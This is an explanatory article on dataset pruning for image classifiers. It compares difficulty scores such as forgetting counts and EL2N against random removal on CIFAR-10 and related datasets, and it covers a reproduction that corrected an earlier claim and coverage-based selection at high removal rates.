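# Removing easy training examples: when a smaller dataset keeps test accuracy and when it does not

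## What it means to remove easy examples and keep accuracy

Dataset pruning, also called coreset selection, means deleting part of a training set before training a machine-learning model on it. The coreset is the subset that remains. Much of the work on pruning concerns easy examples, which a model learns early, predicts correctly with confidence, or rarely gets wrong. Many datasets contain a lot of easy examples, and a model that already answers them correctly appears to have little left to learn from them. Whether a model trained without them is as accurate on new data depends on how many researchers remove, how they measure easiness, and which examples remain.

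In the simplest setting, each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a correct answer, the label ("truck"). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions move towards the labels. A model with enough weights can memorise its training set, so researchers measure its accuracy on a test set that it never trains on. Held-out accuracy is the share of test examples the model gets right, and error is the share it gets wrong. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, trained a ResNet-18, a common image network of modest size, on all 50,000 and measured 95.42% held-out accuracy, an error of 4.58%, or about 458 wrong answers.

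The removal rate is the share of the training set that researchers delete, so a rate of 30% leaves 70%. The accuracy gap is the held-out accuracy after training on the full set minus the held-out accuracy after training on the reduced set, in percentage points. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (Schuller and Ganacim, 2026) formally defines the ideal subset as the one, among all subsets up to a permitted size, whose trained model has the lowest expected loss on new data. Nobody can try every subset, so in practice a subset counts as good if it is much smaller than the full set and the model trained on it does nearly as well, within a tolerance that the researcher chooses.

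### Why anyone deletes data

People usually remove easy examples to reduce the computation needed for training. Error falls slowly as datasets grow. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) note in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that going from 3% to 2% error might take ten times as much data, computation or energy. If the extra examples add so little, many of them probably repeat information found in others. A smaller dataset also saves computation repeatedly, because developers train on the same data many times while adjusting a model's settings.

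Labels also cost money. In remote sensing, Schuller and Ganacim's example, unlabelled images are abundant but expert labels are expensive. Most difficulty scores don't reduce this cost because they compare a prediction with the true label, so someone must label every example first. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) describes scoring the pool with labels guessed by a model, then using true labels only for the examples that are kept.

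Some researchers also want training to emphasize harder cases. In *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training* (2019), easy images looked alike, while hard images varied and contributed more to held-out accuracy. But hard examples include labelling mistakes as well as informative cases. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) gave random labels to 20% of CIFAR-10, and the mislabelled images were among those the network forgot most often. Removing easy examples therefore raises the proportion of wrong labels (label noise) in the remaining data.

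### The standard experiment

Nearly every study of the question runs some version of the same procedure:

1. Train a model on the full training set and give every example a difficulty score.
2. Sort the examples from easiest to hardest.
3. Delete the easiest share, say 30%.
4. Train a fresh model, from new random starting weights, on the remainder.
5. Delete the same number of examples by lot from the full set and train another fresh model on what that leaves.
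6. Measure these two models, and one trained on the full set, on the same untouched test set.

In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) describe the core of the procedure as ranking the examples, removing some and retraining the model. Repeating these steps at several removal rates gives a curve of accuracy against the amount of data removed.

The model in step 4 has to be trained from scratch because the one that produced the scores has already learned from the deleted examples. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, also used different random seeds for scoring and evaluation. They averaged each score over ten training runs and each accuracy over four. Averaging matters when the accuracy gap is a fraction of a percentage point, since two runs of the same network on the same data differ a little by chance.

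The test set must also stay whole. It contains easy cases in their natural proportion, so a model trained mostly on hard examples must still get the easy ones right. Researchers sometimes use the test set for more than the final measurement. For subsets of a fixed size, Liu and Han report the best test accuracy a model reached at any point in training. This in effect uses the test set to choose when to stop, which slightly inflates every model's accuracy. For comparisons at equal compute, they report the final accuracy instead.

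### Three families of difficulty score

One family of methods records how a model behaves on each example during training. Toneva and colleagues say a forgetting event occurs when the network misclassifies an example it previously classified correctly. An example's forgetting score is the number of these events during training. An example that the network learns on the third presentation and never gets wrong again scores zero, and one that it never learns gets an infinite score. Checking every example after every weight update would take far too long, so they checked each one only when it came up for training, which gives a lower bound on the true count.

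Paul and colleagues wanted a score that was available earlier. Their EL2N score takes the vector of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, subtracts the true label (a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere), and measures the length of the difference:

EL2N = average over networks of ‖p − y‖₂

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. A network that predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an error vector of length 0.12, and one that predicts (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) has an error vector of length 1.07. The largest possible length is about 1.41. Paul and colleagues measured this length, called EL2N, after 10 or 20 passes through the data and averaged it over ten networks because scores from a single network worked less well. Other researchers use the name EL2N for different settings. Liu and Han, for example, measure after one pass, so their ranking may not match the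 original.

Margin-based scores measure how far an example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's answer changes from one class to another. For a linear classifier with weight vector J, and labels y of +1 or −1, the margin of an input x is y(J · x). For a network with many classes, it is the raw output for the correct class minus the largest raw output for any other class. If a truck image gets 7 for "truck" and 2 for the runner-up, the margin is 5 and the image is easy; if it gets 3 for "truck" and 4 for "automobile", the margin is −1 and the network is wrong. Distance here has to mean distance in a trained model's representation of the data. Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning*, looked for images near the boundary by checking each CIFAR-10 image's nearest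 neighbour. For 65% of the images the neighbour had a different label, so most of the dataset would count as hard by that measure.

Toneva and colleagues found that the images their network forgot most often also tended to be the ones it got wrong by the widest margin (a rank correlation of −0.74). They compare forgettable examples to support vectors, the few points that determine the boundary in a support vector machine, a classical type of classifier. By this analogy, one could remove points deep inside their class without moving the boundary.

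Neither approach suits a model that writes out a long answer, as a language model does with a mathematics problem. The natural score there is the pass rate, which is the share of correct attempts when the model tries the problem several times with some randomness. The estimate is coarse when attempts are few. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all eight of eight attempts right in 43% of cases, so a rule that deletes every problem with a perfect record will also delete many that the model sometimes fails. Sorscher and colleagues discuss a related score for images, the number of models out of ten that misclassify each image. Work on language data also uses pointwise V-information, a measure from information theory of how many bits the input adds to the model's prediction of the correct label.

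These scores can disagree about which examples are easy. Paul and colleagues found that EL2N and forgetting ranked CIFAR-10 images similarly and gave similar results when used to choose which images to delete. But *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) found that, on language tasks, two methods meant to select difficult examples agreed about as often as random choice would. On synthetic data, one of them mostly selected points that the model classified correctly and that lay far from the boundary, which are easy by the margin definition. *When Less is More* (Marion, Üstün and colleagues, 2023) also points out that what counts as "easy" text depends on the measurement. A claim that easy examples can be removed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model and the score.

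### Easy is not the same as redundant

An easy example is one that a model handles well. An example is redundant if other examples in the training set would make up for its removal. Easiness depends on the example, the model and the score used to measure it, while redundancy also depends on the rest of the training set.

Two identical photographs of a plane against a clear sky show the difference between an easy example and a redundant one. Either photograph is redundant while the other is in the training set. Deleting both may leave the model with no such plane to learn from, although neither photograph has become any harder. The memorisation score, which Sorscher and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring redundancy than the other scores do. It measures how much the probability of a correct prediction for an example rises when that example is in the training set. If the rise is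 small, the remaining data suffice. But the score only tests the removal of one example at a time, and it takes a lot of computation.

The argument behind EL2N has a similar limit. Paul and colleagues prove a bound on how much leaving one example out of one training step can change the rate at which the loss on any other example falls. The bound is a constant times the size of the left-out example's gradient, the weight change it calls for. EL2N approximates that size, so an example with a low score can have little influence in that step. The proof does not cover deleting 15,000 low-scoring examples at once and training to the end without them.

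Training on hard examples can give a network much of what it needs to classify easy ones. Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained on the two groups alternately, 20 passes at a time. Accuracy on the unforgettable images slipped only mildly during training on the forgettable ones, but accuracy on the forgettable images fell sharply during training on the unforgettable ones.

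As more examples are deleted, the remaining ones provide less support. Freese and Theunissen tested this by reversing the ranking. When they deleted nearly the whole training set, models trained on the examples that forgetting and EL2N rank as least important did better than those trained on the most important ones, and random subsets did better than either. They conclude that pruning can reduce redundancy but cannot remove it entirely, because an example that is redundant in a large set may be essential in a small one.

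### Matching the full set and beating a random subset

The standard experiment compares the reduced set with both the full set and a random subset of equal size. The accuracy gap between the reduced and full sets matters to someone deciding whether to delete data at all. The comparison with the random subset tests the difficulty score. A good result on one comparison is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

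Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, report CIFAR-10 results showing that removing easy examples does not always keep accuracy. Their network reached 95.25% when trained on the full set. They compare a method that deletes the least-forgotten images first with their own, which at this removal rate discards the hardest 10% and then samples from the rest across all levels of difficulty.

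| Removal rate and method | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Gain over random removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, least forgotten first | 95.36% | −0.11 | +1.03 |
| 70%, least forgotten first | 90.56% | 4.69 | −0.38 |
| 70%, sampled across difficulty | 92.97% | 2.28 | +2.03 |

At 30% the reduced set passes both tests. At 70% the sampled subset clearly beats random removal but is still more than two points less accurate than the full set, so beating random removal doesn't by itself justify discarding the data. A small loss against the full set doesn't by itself show that the scoring method works well, either. Freese and Theunissen deleted about 90% of the training images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with negligible loss, but random removal came within two points of the scored subsets. Most of that success is due to how much spare data MNIST contains.

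Random removal is a stronger baseline than it sounds. Schuller and Ganacim explain that it is unbiased, meaning that the average of any quantity over a random subset equals, in expectation, its average over the full set. A random subset therefore keeps roughly the original mix of classes and of common and rare cases, whereas removing examples by difficulty deliberately changes that mix. Okanovic and colleagues strengthen the baseline by repeatedly drawing a new random subset during training, so the model sees far more of the data over time. This reduces computation but not the number of labels needed, since any example may be drawn.

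### Passes and update steps

Researchers must also decide how long to train on a reduced set. A pass, or epoch, is one trip through the training data, and an update step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Paul and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, which comes to 390 steps per pass and 78,000 steps over 200 passes. After deleting half the images, a pass takes 195 steps. A researcher can then keep the 200 passes, which halves the steps to 39,000 and roughly halves the computation, or keep the 78,000 steps, which takes 400 passes over the smaller set and as much computation as before.

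Paul and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, as did Zheng and colleagues, who used 40,000 steps on CIFAR-10 at every removal rate. At high removal rates, this means repeating the remaining examples many times. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* that a model trained on a 2% subset needs about 5,000 passes to match 100 passes over the full set. Liu and Han's main comparison instead gives every CIFAR-10 subset 200 passes, and *Data-Efficient Training of CNNs and Transformers with Coresets* (2023) also holds the number of passes constant.

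When models are trained on the full and reduced datasets for the same number of steps, an accuracy gap reflects the effect of removing the examples, but the smaller dataset saves no training time even if accuracy is unchanged. Training for the same number of passes does save time, because a pass over the smaller dataset takes fewer updates. A gap may then come from the missing examples or from the fewer updates, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

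Scoring examples also takes computation. Training ten networks for 20 passes each, as for EL2N, uses 200 passes, as much as a complete training run. If half the data is then removed and the number of passes stays fixed, each later run saves the equivalent of 100 full passes, so it takes two runs to make up for the scoring. Random removal gives the same saving from the first run. Liu and Han included selection time when they compared methods at sixteen time limits on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes. At every limit, the best method was one that did not scan the data first: random subsets, repeatedly redrawn random subsets, or training on the full set for fewer passes.

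## MNIST and CIFAR-10: deleting the images a network never forgets

Toneva and colleagues came to data deletion through catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on one task and then on a second often loses its ability on the first. They asked whether something similar happens within a single dataset, since each update fits the weights to one small batch of images and may worsen the fit to images the network has already learned. If the network still classifies an image correctly after thousands of updates on other images, that image probably has a lot in common with them, and the network might not need to train on it.

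### Counting forgetting events

For each training image, Toneva and colleagues stored two numbers: whether the network's last answer was right (at the start, "wrong") and a count of forgetting events (at the start, zero). Every batch then went through the same steps:

1. Classify the images in the batch with the current weights.
2. Add one to the count of any image that the network got right last time and gets wrong now.
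3. Store the new answers.
4. Update the weights on the batch.

Over 200 passes through CIFAR-10, each image is checked 200 times. The checks add almost no computation because training already produces the predictions, but getting the scores still requires a training run. A network can't forget an image it never got right, so these images get an infinite score. Otherwise, the hardest images would be sorted among the easiest. Images with equal counts are placed in random order.

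The experiments used MNIST with a small network (0.8% test error) and CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 (3.99%). They also used permuted MNIST, which is between the two in difficulty and applies the same shuffle of pixels to every MNIST image. The shuffle breaks up local shapes that this kind of network relies on, such as the horizontal bar of a 7. For these three datasets, the table counts only images that the network never forgot in any of five runs with different random seeds. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 small photographs in 100 classes, so it has 500 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

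| Dataset | Never-forgotten images | Share of training set | Removed with accuracy maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55,012 | 91.7% | about 80% |
| Permuted MNIST | 45,181 | 75.3% | about 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,628 | 31.3% | about 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,809 | 7.6% | about 8% |

The CIFAR-10 images that the network never forgets show a centred, easily recognised object. The most forgotten ones are ambiguous, such as a truck on a brown background. In CIFAR-100, the 36 most forgotten images all occur more than once under different labels. One photograph is labelled both "girl" and "baby", and a picture of an oak is also labelled as a willow. The network can fit one of those labels only by getting the other wrong.

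A ranking is useful for deletion only if it holds across training runs. Toneva and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.89 between the forgetting counts of two runs with different seeds, and 0.976 between the totals of two groups of five runs. They also estimated how much forgetting happens by chance, using a copy of the network that received shuffled versions of the real weight updates. Images in that copy were forgotten at most twice, and usually less than once.

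The ranking is less stable in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), which adapts already trained networks to smaller datasets, one of them a collection of bird photographs. With identical training images in every run, the correlation between seeds was only 0.37 to 0.59. An earlier version reported a correlation near zero because it matched images by their position in the file, even though the runs had used different subsets. The corrected figures still suggest that the list of never-forgotten images would change a good deal from one run to the next.

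### What deletion did to accuracy

To test whether the never-forgotten images mattered, Toneva and colleagues deleted images in order of forgetting count and retrained from scratch with the same settings, averaging over five seeds. On CIFAR-10 they could remove 30% of the images with accuracy comparable to the full set, and 35% with a loss of less than 0.2 points, or fewer than 20 of the 10,000 test images. Random removal did worse from the start. Chang and Lipson (2019), in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, put the loss from randomly removing 30% of the images at about one point, which agrees with later figures from Zheng and colleagues.

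On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy held until roughly all the never-forgotten images had been removed. On MNIST, it held only until about 80% of the training set had been removed, which leaves some 7,000 never-forgotten images in place. On permuted MNIST, about 15,000 had to stay. Accuracy can therefore depend on keeping an image, or others like it, in the training set even if the network never forgets it. The share of never-forgotten images is not enough to determine how much of a new dataset can be safely removed.

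In a second test, Toneva and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by forgetting count and deleted one block of 5,000 images at a time, training on the other 45,000 each time. Over most of the range, deleting blocks that the network had forgotten more often reduced accuracy more. But deleting the most forgotten images reduced accuracy less than deleting somewhat easier ones. Toneva and colleagues suggest that some of these images hurt the network, perhaps because they are outliers or have wrong labels. If so, a rule that always keeps the hardest images will keep some that would be better to delete.

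### The support-vector explanation

The analogy with support vectors refers to support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary farthest from the nearest example on either side. Suppose six examples lie on a line, with −5, −4 and −1 in the minus class and 1, 4 and 5 in the plus class. The closest opposing pair is −1 and 1, so these are the support vectors, and the boundary falls halfway between them, at 0.

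| Examples deleted | Closest opposing pair | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 and 1 | 0 |
| −5, −4, 4, 5 | −1 and 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −4 and 1 | −1.5 |

Deleting the four outer examples, two-thirds of the data, does not move the boundary. Deleting the example at −1 moves it to −1.5, so a new minus example at −1 would fall on the plus side. On this reading, never-forgotten images are like the outer examples and forgettable images are like the inner ones.

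The outer points are disposable only because of how this classifier works. A classifier that puts the boundary halfway between the averages of the two classes depends on these easy examples. With all six examples, the averages are −3.33 and 3.33 and the boundary is again 0. Deleting −5 and −4 moves the minus average to −1 and the boundary to 1.17, so the classifier gets the plus example at 1 wrong.

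There is a theoretical reason to think that neural networks tend towards the first kind of classifier. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step weight adjustment also used to train neural networks, on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. They proved that with the usual classification losses it converges to the maximum-margin boundary, although the loss doesn't explicitly require a large margin. An example's pull on the weights shrinks roughly exponentially with its margin. It also grows in proportion to the size of the input, but that matters much less. In the six-point example, when the weight is 1, the example at 1 pulls about 5 times as hard as the one at 4 (1 · e⁻¹ against 4 · e⁻⁴). When the weight has grown to 3, the ratio is about 2,000.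 The weight keeps growing throughout training, so eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter.

The analogy with a deep network is loose in several places, and some of them show up even in the toy example:

- The convergence is very slow. The distance to the maximum-margin solution shrinks in proportion to 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Ordinary training stops well before the outer points have stopped mattering.
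- The proof covers boundaries that pass through the origin. Soudry and colleagues point out that if the classifier also learns an offset in the usual way, gradient descent heads for a slightly different solution, which penalises the offset as well. With −1 deleted, that solution puts the boundary at −1 instead of −1.5.
- The result is specific to plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each weight, leads to a different solution.
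- The positions on the line are fixed in the example. A deep network computes them from pixels with layers that it learns from the same training data, so deleting the outer examples can move the inner ones.

Wrong labels cause a further problem, because if a point at −4.5 were labeled plus, no boundary could separate the classes in the six-point example and the theorem would no longer apply. The images that networks forget most often include mislabeled ones, and the network tends to get these wrong by a wide margin, whereas a support vector in separable data sits on the correct side of the boundary. The support-vector picture therefore explains well why plain images of planes are dispensable, but it explains much less about the images at the hard end of the ranking.

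### Scoring after a few passes: EL2N

Forgetting counts settle late. Toneva and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 ranking became very stable after about 75 passes, with a reasonable approximation at 25. Paul and colleagues looked for a score that would work sooner. They started from the size of the weight change that an example calls for, which they named GraNd (gradient norm), averaged over several training runs. For the standard classification loss this weight change, the gradient, is a sum over the classes:

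gradient = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) · ∇fₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ∇fₖ is the gradient of the network's raw output for class k with respect to the weights. If these gradients are roughly perpendicular to each other and about equally long for all classes and images, the length of the sum is proportional to ‖p − y‖₂. This is the EL2N score, which takes only the network's predictions to compute. Paul and colleagues found that the approximation becomes accurate after a few passes over the training data, and that EL2N worked even better than GraNd for choosing which images to delete.

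"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reports tests of EL2N scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which has 180,000 training images in ten classes. One group of experiments fixed the removal rate and varied how early the scores were computed, up to pass 20. Another group computed the scores at pass 20, varied the removal rate, and used forgetting scores from a complete 200-pass run for comparison. The early EL2N scores compared well with the forgetting scores. With half of CIFAR-10 removed and the number of update steps unchanged, the network saw each remaining image twice as often, and accuracy was slightly higher than with the full set. The result for CIFAR-100 is less clear, because the paper describes removing 25% of the images as causing no loss in one place and a 1% loss in another.

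The averaging over ten runs matters more than it may seem. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, measured how much of the variation in a score between images would reappear if one retrained with a new seed. For EL2N from a single network this share, the reliability, is 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 on CIFAR-100, so over 40% of the variation is noise from the seed. Averaging K runs raises a reliability r according to a standard formula:

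reliability of the average = K·r / (1 + (K − 1)·r)

If scores from single runs correlate with each other at r = 0.55, scores averaged over two runs correlate at 0.71, and scores averaged over ten runs correlate at 0.92. Someone who scores images with one network to save computation will delete a fair number of them because of that network's random seed.

Paul and colleagues also sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N, trained on a window containing 40% of the images, and slid the window from the easy end towards the hard end. Accuracy rose until the window took in the very hardest images, and the best window left out about 500 of them. When they gave 10% of the images random labels, the best window left out more. With a window of 50% and clean labels, leaving out the hardest images no longer helped. They propose choosing both ends of the window on a validation set, which is data held out for making such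 choices.

Paul and colleagues tested three variants of the EL2N score that ignore the label, and none did significantly better than random removal when half of CIFAR-10 was removed. The useful information therefore comes from comparing the prediction with the label. They also found no correlation between EL2N and memorisation scores for 1,015 CIFAR-100 images, which is a reason not to treat a low EL2N score as proof that an image is redundant.

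### Kirsch's reproduction

More surprisingly, Paul and colleagues reported in the 2021 version of the paper that GraNd worked even at initialisation, when the network's weights are still random. They also reported that in some cases a subset chosen this way was competitive with the full set. If that were right, one could find the easy images without any training.

Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, suspected that the initial score mostly reflected how large an image's pixel values are. In a linear classifier, the length of the gradient equals ‖p − y‖ times the length of the input vector. Before training, the predictions are close to uniform, so with ten classes ‖p − y‖ is about 0.95 for every image. Ranking images by gradient length therefore amounts to ranking them by input length. Kirsch found a strong correlation between the two lengths in three implementations.

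Kirsch then repeated the CIFAR-10 deletion experiments with an updated version of the original code and with a separate, much faster program that trains in 12 passes. The EL2N result at pass 20 reproduced, and GraNd computed after some training did about as well as EL2N. Neither GraNd at initialisation nor input length did better than random removal, and in the fast program GraNd at initialisation did worse.

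The cause was a bug in the software library that stored the networks. When the code requested the network at step 0, the loading function treated the zero as if no step had been given and returned the latest saved network, so the "untrained" networks had finished training. The library's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues didn't know about it and hadn't rerun their experiments. They published a corrected version in 2023 that withdraws the claim. Kirsch counted one of the paper's six contributions as failing to reproduce. The main EL2N result stands, but the paper no longer provides evidence that an untrained network can be used to separate easy images from hard ones.

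### Keeping some of the easy images

In *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training* (2019), Kishida and Nakayama scored each image by its loss early in training, averaged over ten runs, with a low loss meaning easy. They then removed images at random, with the odds weighted towards easy images, hard images, or neither. On CIFAR-10, removing mainly hard images reduced accuracy the most at every removal rate. Removing mainly easy images worked at low removal rates, but accuracy fell sharply past a certain point.

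They explain this with a dataset in which most of the dogs are white and a few are black. The network learns the white dogs first, so these become the easy examples. Deleting some of them does little harm, but a network trained on too few will fail on most of the dogs in the test set, which has the same mix.

The best results came from deleting in stages. Kishida and Nakayama removed 10% of the dataset, retrained to score the remaining images again, and repeated this until they reached the target. This keeps some of the easy images, probably because white dogs stop being the easiest images once few of them are left, so the next round doesn't remove them. A ranking computed once on the full dataset doesn't reflect that change.

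They also compared the easiest tenth of the images at the start of training with the easiest tenth at the end. The overlap on CIFAR-10 was between 13% and 24%, depending on the network, compared with 10% expected by chance. They conclude that the images they count as easy probably differ from the ones Toneva and colleagues call unforgettable. That may overstate the difference, because most images have a loss close to zero at the end of training, and tiny differences in loss could decide which ones fall in the easiest tenth.

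### Later tests on the same datasets

Later experiments confirm that a network can do without a good part of CIFAR-10, but they suggest that choosing the images by score helps less than earlier results implied. Freese and Theunissen retested both forgetting and EL2N scores with a different kind of network, a VGG-16, and a training set of 45,000 images. They could remove about 40% of the images with negligible loss of accuracy. At that removal rate, the scores beat random removal by about two points, and the advantage looked smaller still over the whole range of removal rates.

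The finding that half of CIFAR-10 is superfluous has also weakened somewhat. *Adaptive Dataset Quantization* (2025) reports 94.80% for a network trained on the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores, against 95.45% for the full set and 93.40% for a random half. The score still helps, but there is now a gap of 0.65 points where Paul and colleagues had found a slight gain. Some of the difference may come from how each team computed the scores. For CIFAR-100 the results are much worse:

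| Half of the training set removed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, for comparison | 95.45% | 78.21% |
| Lowest EL2N scores removed | 94.80% | 68.10% |
| Random removal | 93.40% | 71.07% |

On CIFAR-100, training on the EL2N subset gives test accuracy three points lower than training on a random one, at a removal rate that did almost no harm on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so fewer can be spared. The scores do even worse when 70% or more of the data is removed, and *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) offers a theoretical explanation for this failure.

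Label noise is the other main limit. Paul and colleagues had tested EL2N with 10% random labels, on subsets of 40% and 50% of CIFAR-10. Freese and Theunissen gave 30% of the training images wrong labels and deleted the easy images first, across the full range of removal rates. Accuracy collapsed with both scores as wrong labels made up a growing share of the remaining images. When they deleted the hardest images first instead, accuracy rose at the start. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N did about as well as a procedure that was given the list of wrong labels and deleted those images first. Their label noise was artificial and random, and they caution that real datasets contain a wider range of problem images.

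## CIFAR-10 again: what happens when most of the data goes

On CIFAR-10, deleting the least-forgotten images first works until roughly two-thirds of the images are gone. Beyond that, accuracy falls so fast that a random subset of the same size does much better. Zheng and colleagues measured this with a ResNet-18, training five networks with different random seeds for every entry below. The network reached about 95.2% accuracy when trained on the full set.

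| Removal rate | Random removal | Least forgotten first | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.33% | 95.36% | +1.03 |
| 50% | 93.40% | 95.29% | +1.89 |
| 70% | 90.94% | 90.56% | −0.38 |
| 80% | 87.98% | 62.74% | −25.24 |
| 90% | 79.04% | 34.03% | −45.01 |

The two methods have equal accuracy at about 67%, by linear interpolation between the 50% and 70% rows. At 70% they are practically tied, because the accuracy of the forgetting-based subset varied by 1.8 points across seeds. At 90% the difference in accuracy amounts to 4,500 of the 10,000 test images.

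Other groups find that forgetting falls behind random removal at about the same point. Choi, Ki and Chung (2024), in *BWS*, measured it 1.75 points ahead with 60% of the data removed and 0.78 behind with 70% removed. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, measured it 0.92 points behind at 70% and 37 behind at 90%. At 90%, their random subsets gave 83.74% accuracy, against 79.04% for those of Zheng and colleagues, but the training recipes differed a good deal. Zheng and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps with batches of 256, so each of the 5,000 remaining images went through the network about 2,000 times. Cho and colleagues made 200 passes with batches of 32, having read that small batches help when little data is left. The advantage of a selection method over random removal therefore depends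 partly on how well one trains the random baseline.

The crossing point moves with the dataset. Zheng and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits.

| Dataset | Highest tested rate where least-forgotten-first beats random | Next tested rate, where it loses |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 30% (76.91% against 74.59%) | 50% (68.60% against 71.07%) |
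| CINIC-10 | 50% (89.68% against 87.64%) | 70% (81.96% against 85.13%) |
| SVHN | 70% (94.76% against 93.39%) | 90% (66.57% against 89.58%) |

Removing 70% of CINIC-10 leaves 54,000 images, more than the full CIFAR-10 training set, but selecting images by score still gives lower test accuracy than selecting them at random. So the number of images left does not by itself determine whether the score beats random selection.

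The collapse does not depend on class imbalance. A score can delete nearly all the images of an easy class, but Liu and Han kept the same number of images in every class and accuracy still collapsed. With 5% of CIFAR-10 left, training on images chosen by EL2N after one pass gave 14.98% test accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.52%. Scoring after 20 passes helped but still left EL2N 26 to 30 points below random removal. On a set of 83,000 retinal scans in four classes, a random 5% came within a point of the full set's near-perfect accuracy, while the EL2N subset reached 27.65%, hardly better than guessing.

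### Coverage

Zheng and colleagues argue that the collapse comes from where easy images lie. Images of a common kind resemble one another, so they cluster in dense regions, usually well away from other classes, which makes them easy. Most test images fall in these regions too, because they come from the same distribution. Removing easy images at a low rate only thins the regions out, but at a high rate it empties them, leaving many test images far from anything the network has trained on.

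To measure this, Zheng and colleagues draw a ball of radius r around every kept image. If a new image lands in at least one ball with probability p, the kept set is a "p-partial r-cover" of the distribution. The true distribution is unknown, so they estimate p as the share of test images that land in at least one ball. They measure the distance between two images as the distance between their activations in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on the full dataset.

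Suppose five test images lie 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2 away from their nearest kept image. A radius of 0.6 covers 80% of them, and a radius of 1.2 covers all five. We can plot the radius needed to cover each percentage p of the test images. At a removal rate of 90%, the curves for random removal and for forgetting cross at about p = 80%, so neither subset has better coverage at every p. Zheng and colleagues therefore use the area under the curve, which they prove equals the mean distance from a test image to its nearest kept image (0.6 in the example). A lower value means better coverage.

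| Removal rate | Mean distance, random removal | Mean distance, least forgotten first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.496 | 0.492 |
| 50% | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| 70% | 0.532 | 0.551 |
| 80% | 0.552 | 0.580 |
| 90% | 0.589 | 0.631 |

The distances are nearly equal up to 50% and separate at 70%, where accuracy crosses as well. Zheng and colleagues back the link with a theorem. If the kept set is a p-partial r-cover, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

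average loss on the full training set ≤ r(λ₁ + λ₂LC) + L·√( log(p / (p + ε − 1)) / 2n )

Here n is the number of training examples, C the number of classes and L the largest possible loss. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ limit how quickly the loss and the label probabilities can change with distance from an image. The theorem assumes that these limits exist, the loss is bounded, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the trained network has zero loss on every kept image. The last assumption fails if the kept set includes the same photograph under two labels, and CIFAR-100 contains such photographs. ε must also exceed 1 − p, so if the kept set covers 80% of the distribution, the guarantee holds with probability below 80%.

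The bound becomes looser as r grows, so the loss can be high but need not be. The bound concerns the original training images, so the link to test accuracy rests on the measurements. In these, mean distance separates random removal from forgetting at a fixed high removal rate, but it does not predict accuracy across methods. A random tenth of CIFAR-10 has a mean distance of 0.589 and gives 79.04% test accuracy, while the most-forgotten fifth has better coverage, at 0.580, and gives 62.74%. At a distance of about 0.55, forgetting does better, with 90.56% at 70% removed against 87.98% for random removal at 80% removed.

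Choi and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by forgetting score, cut it into five equal slices and trained a network on each. The network trained on the second-hardest slice classified that slice well, along with the easier 60% of images, which it had never seen. The network trained on the hardest slice did badly on every slice but its own. Its internal features hardly grouped images by class, with a ratio of within-class to between-class spread of 9.33, against 1.68 for the second-hardest slice and 1.04 for the full dataset. These results suggest that a network can do without the easiest images if it can still learn what the classes look like from the rest, and that the very hardest images alone are not enough for this.

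### Sampling across the range of difficulty

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, coverage-centric coreset selection, works with any difficulty score:

1. Delete a fixed share of the hardest examples outright. This share is the cut-off.
2. Divide the range of the remaining scores into 50 bands of equal width. Some bands will hold far more images than others.
3. Take the band with the fewest images. Its allowance is the number of images still to be chosen divided by the number of bands still to be visited.
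4. Draw that many images from the band at random, or take all of them if it holds fewer.
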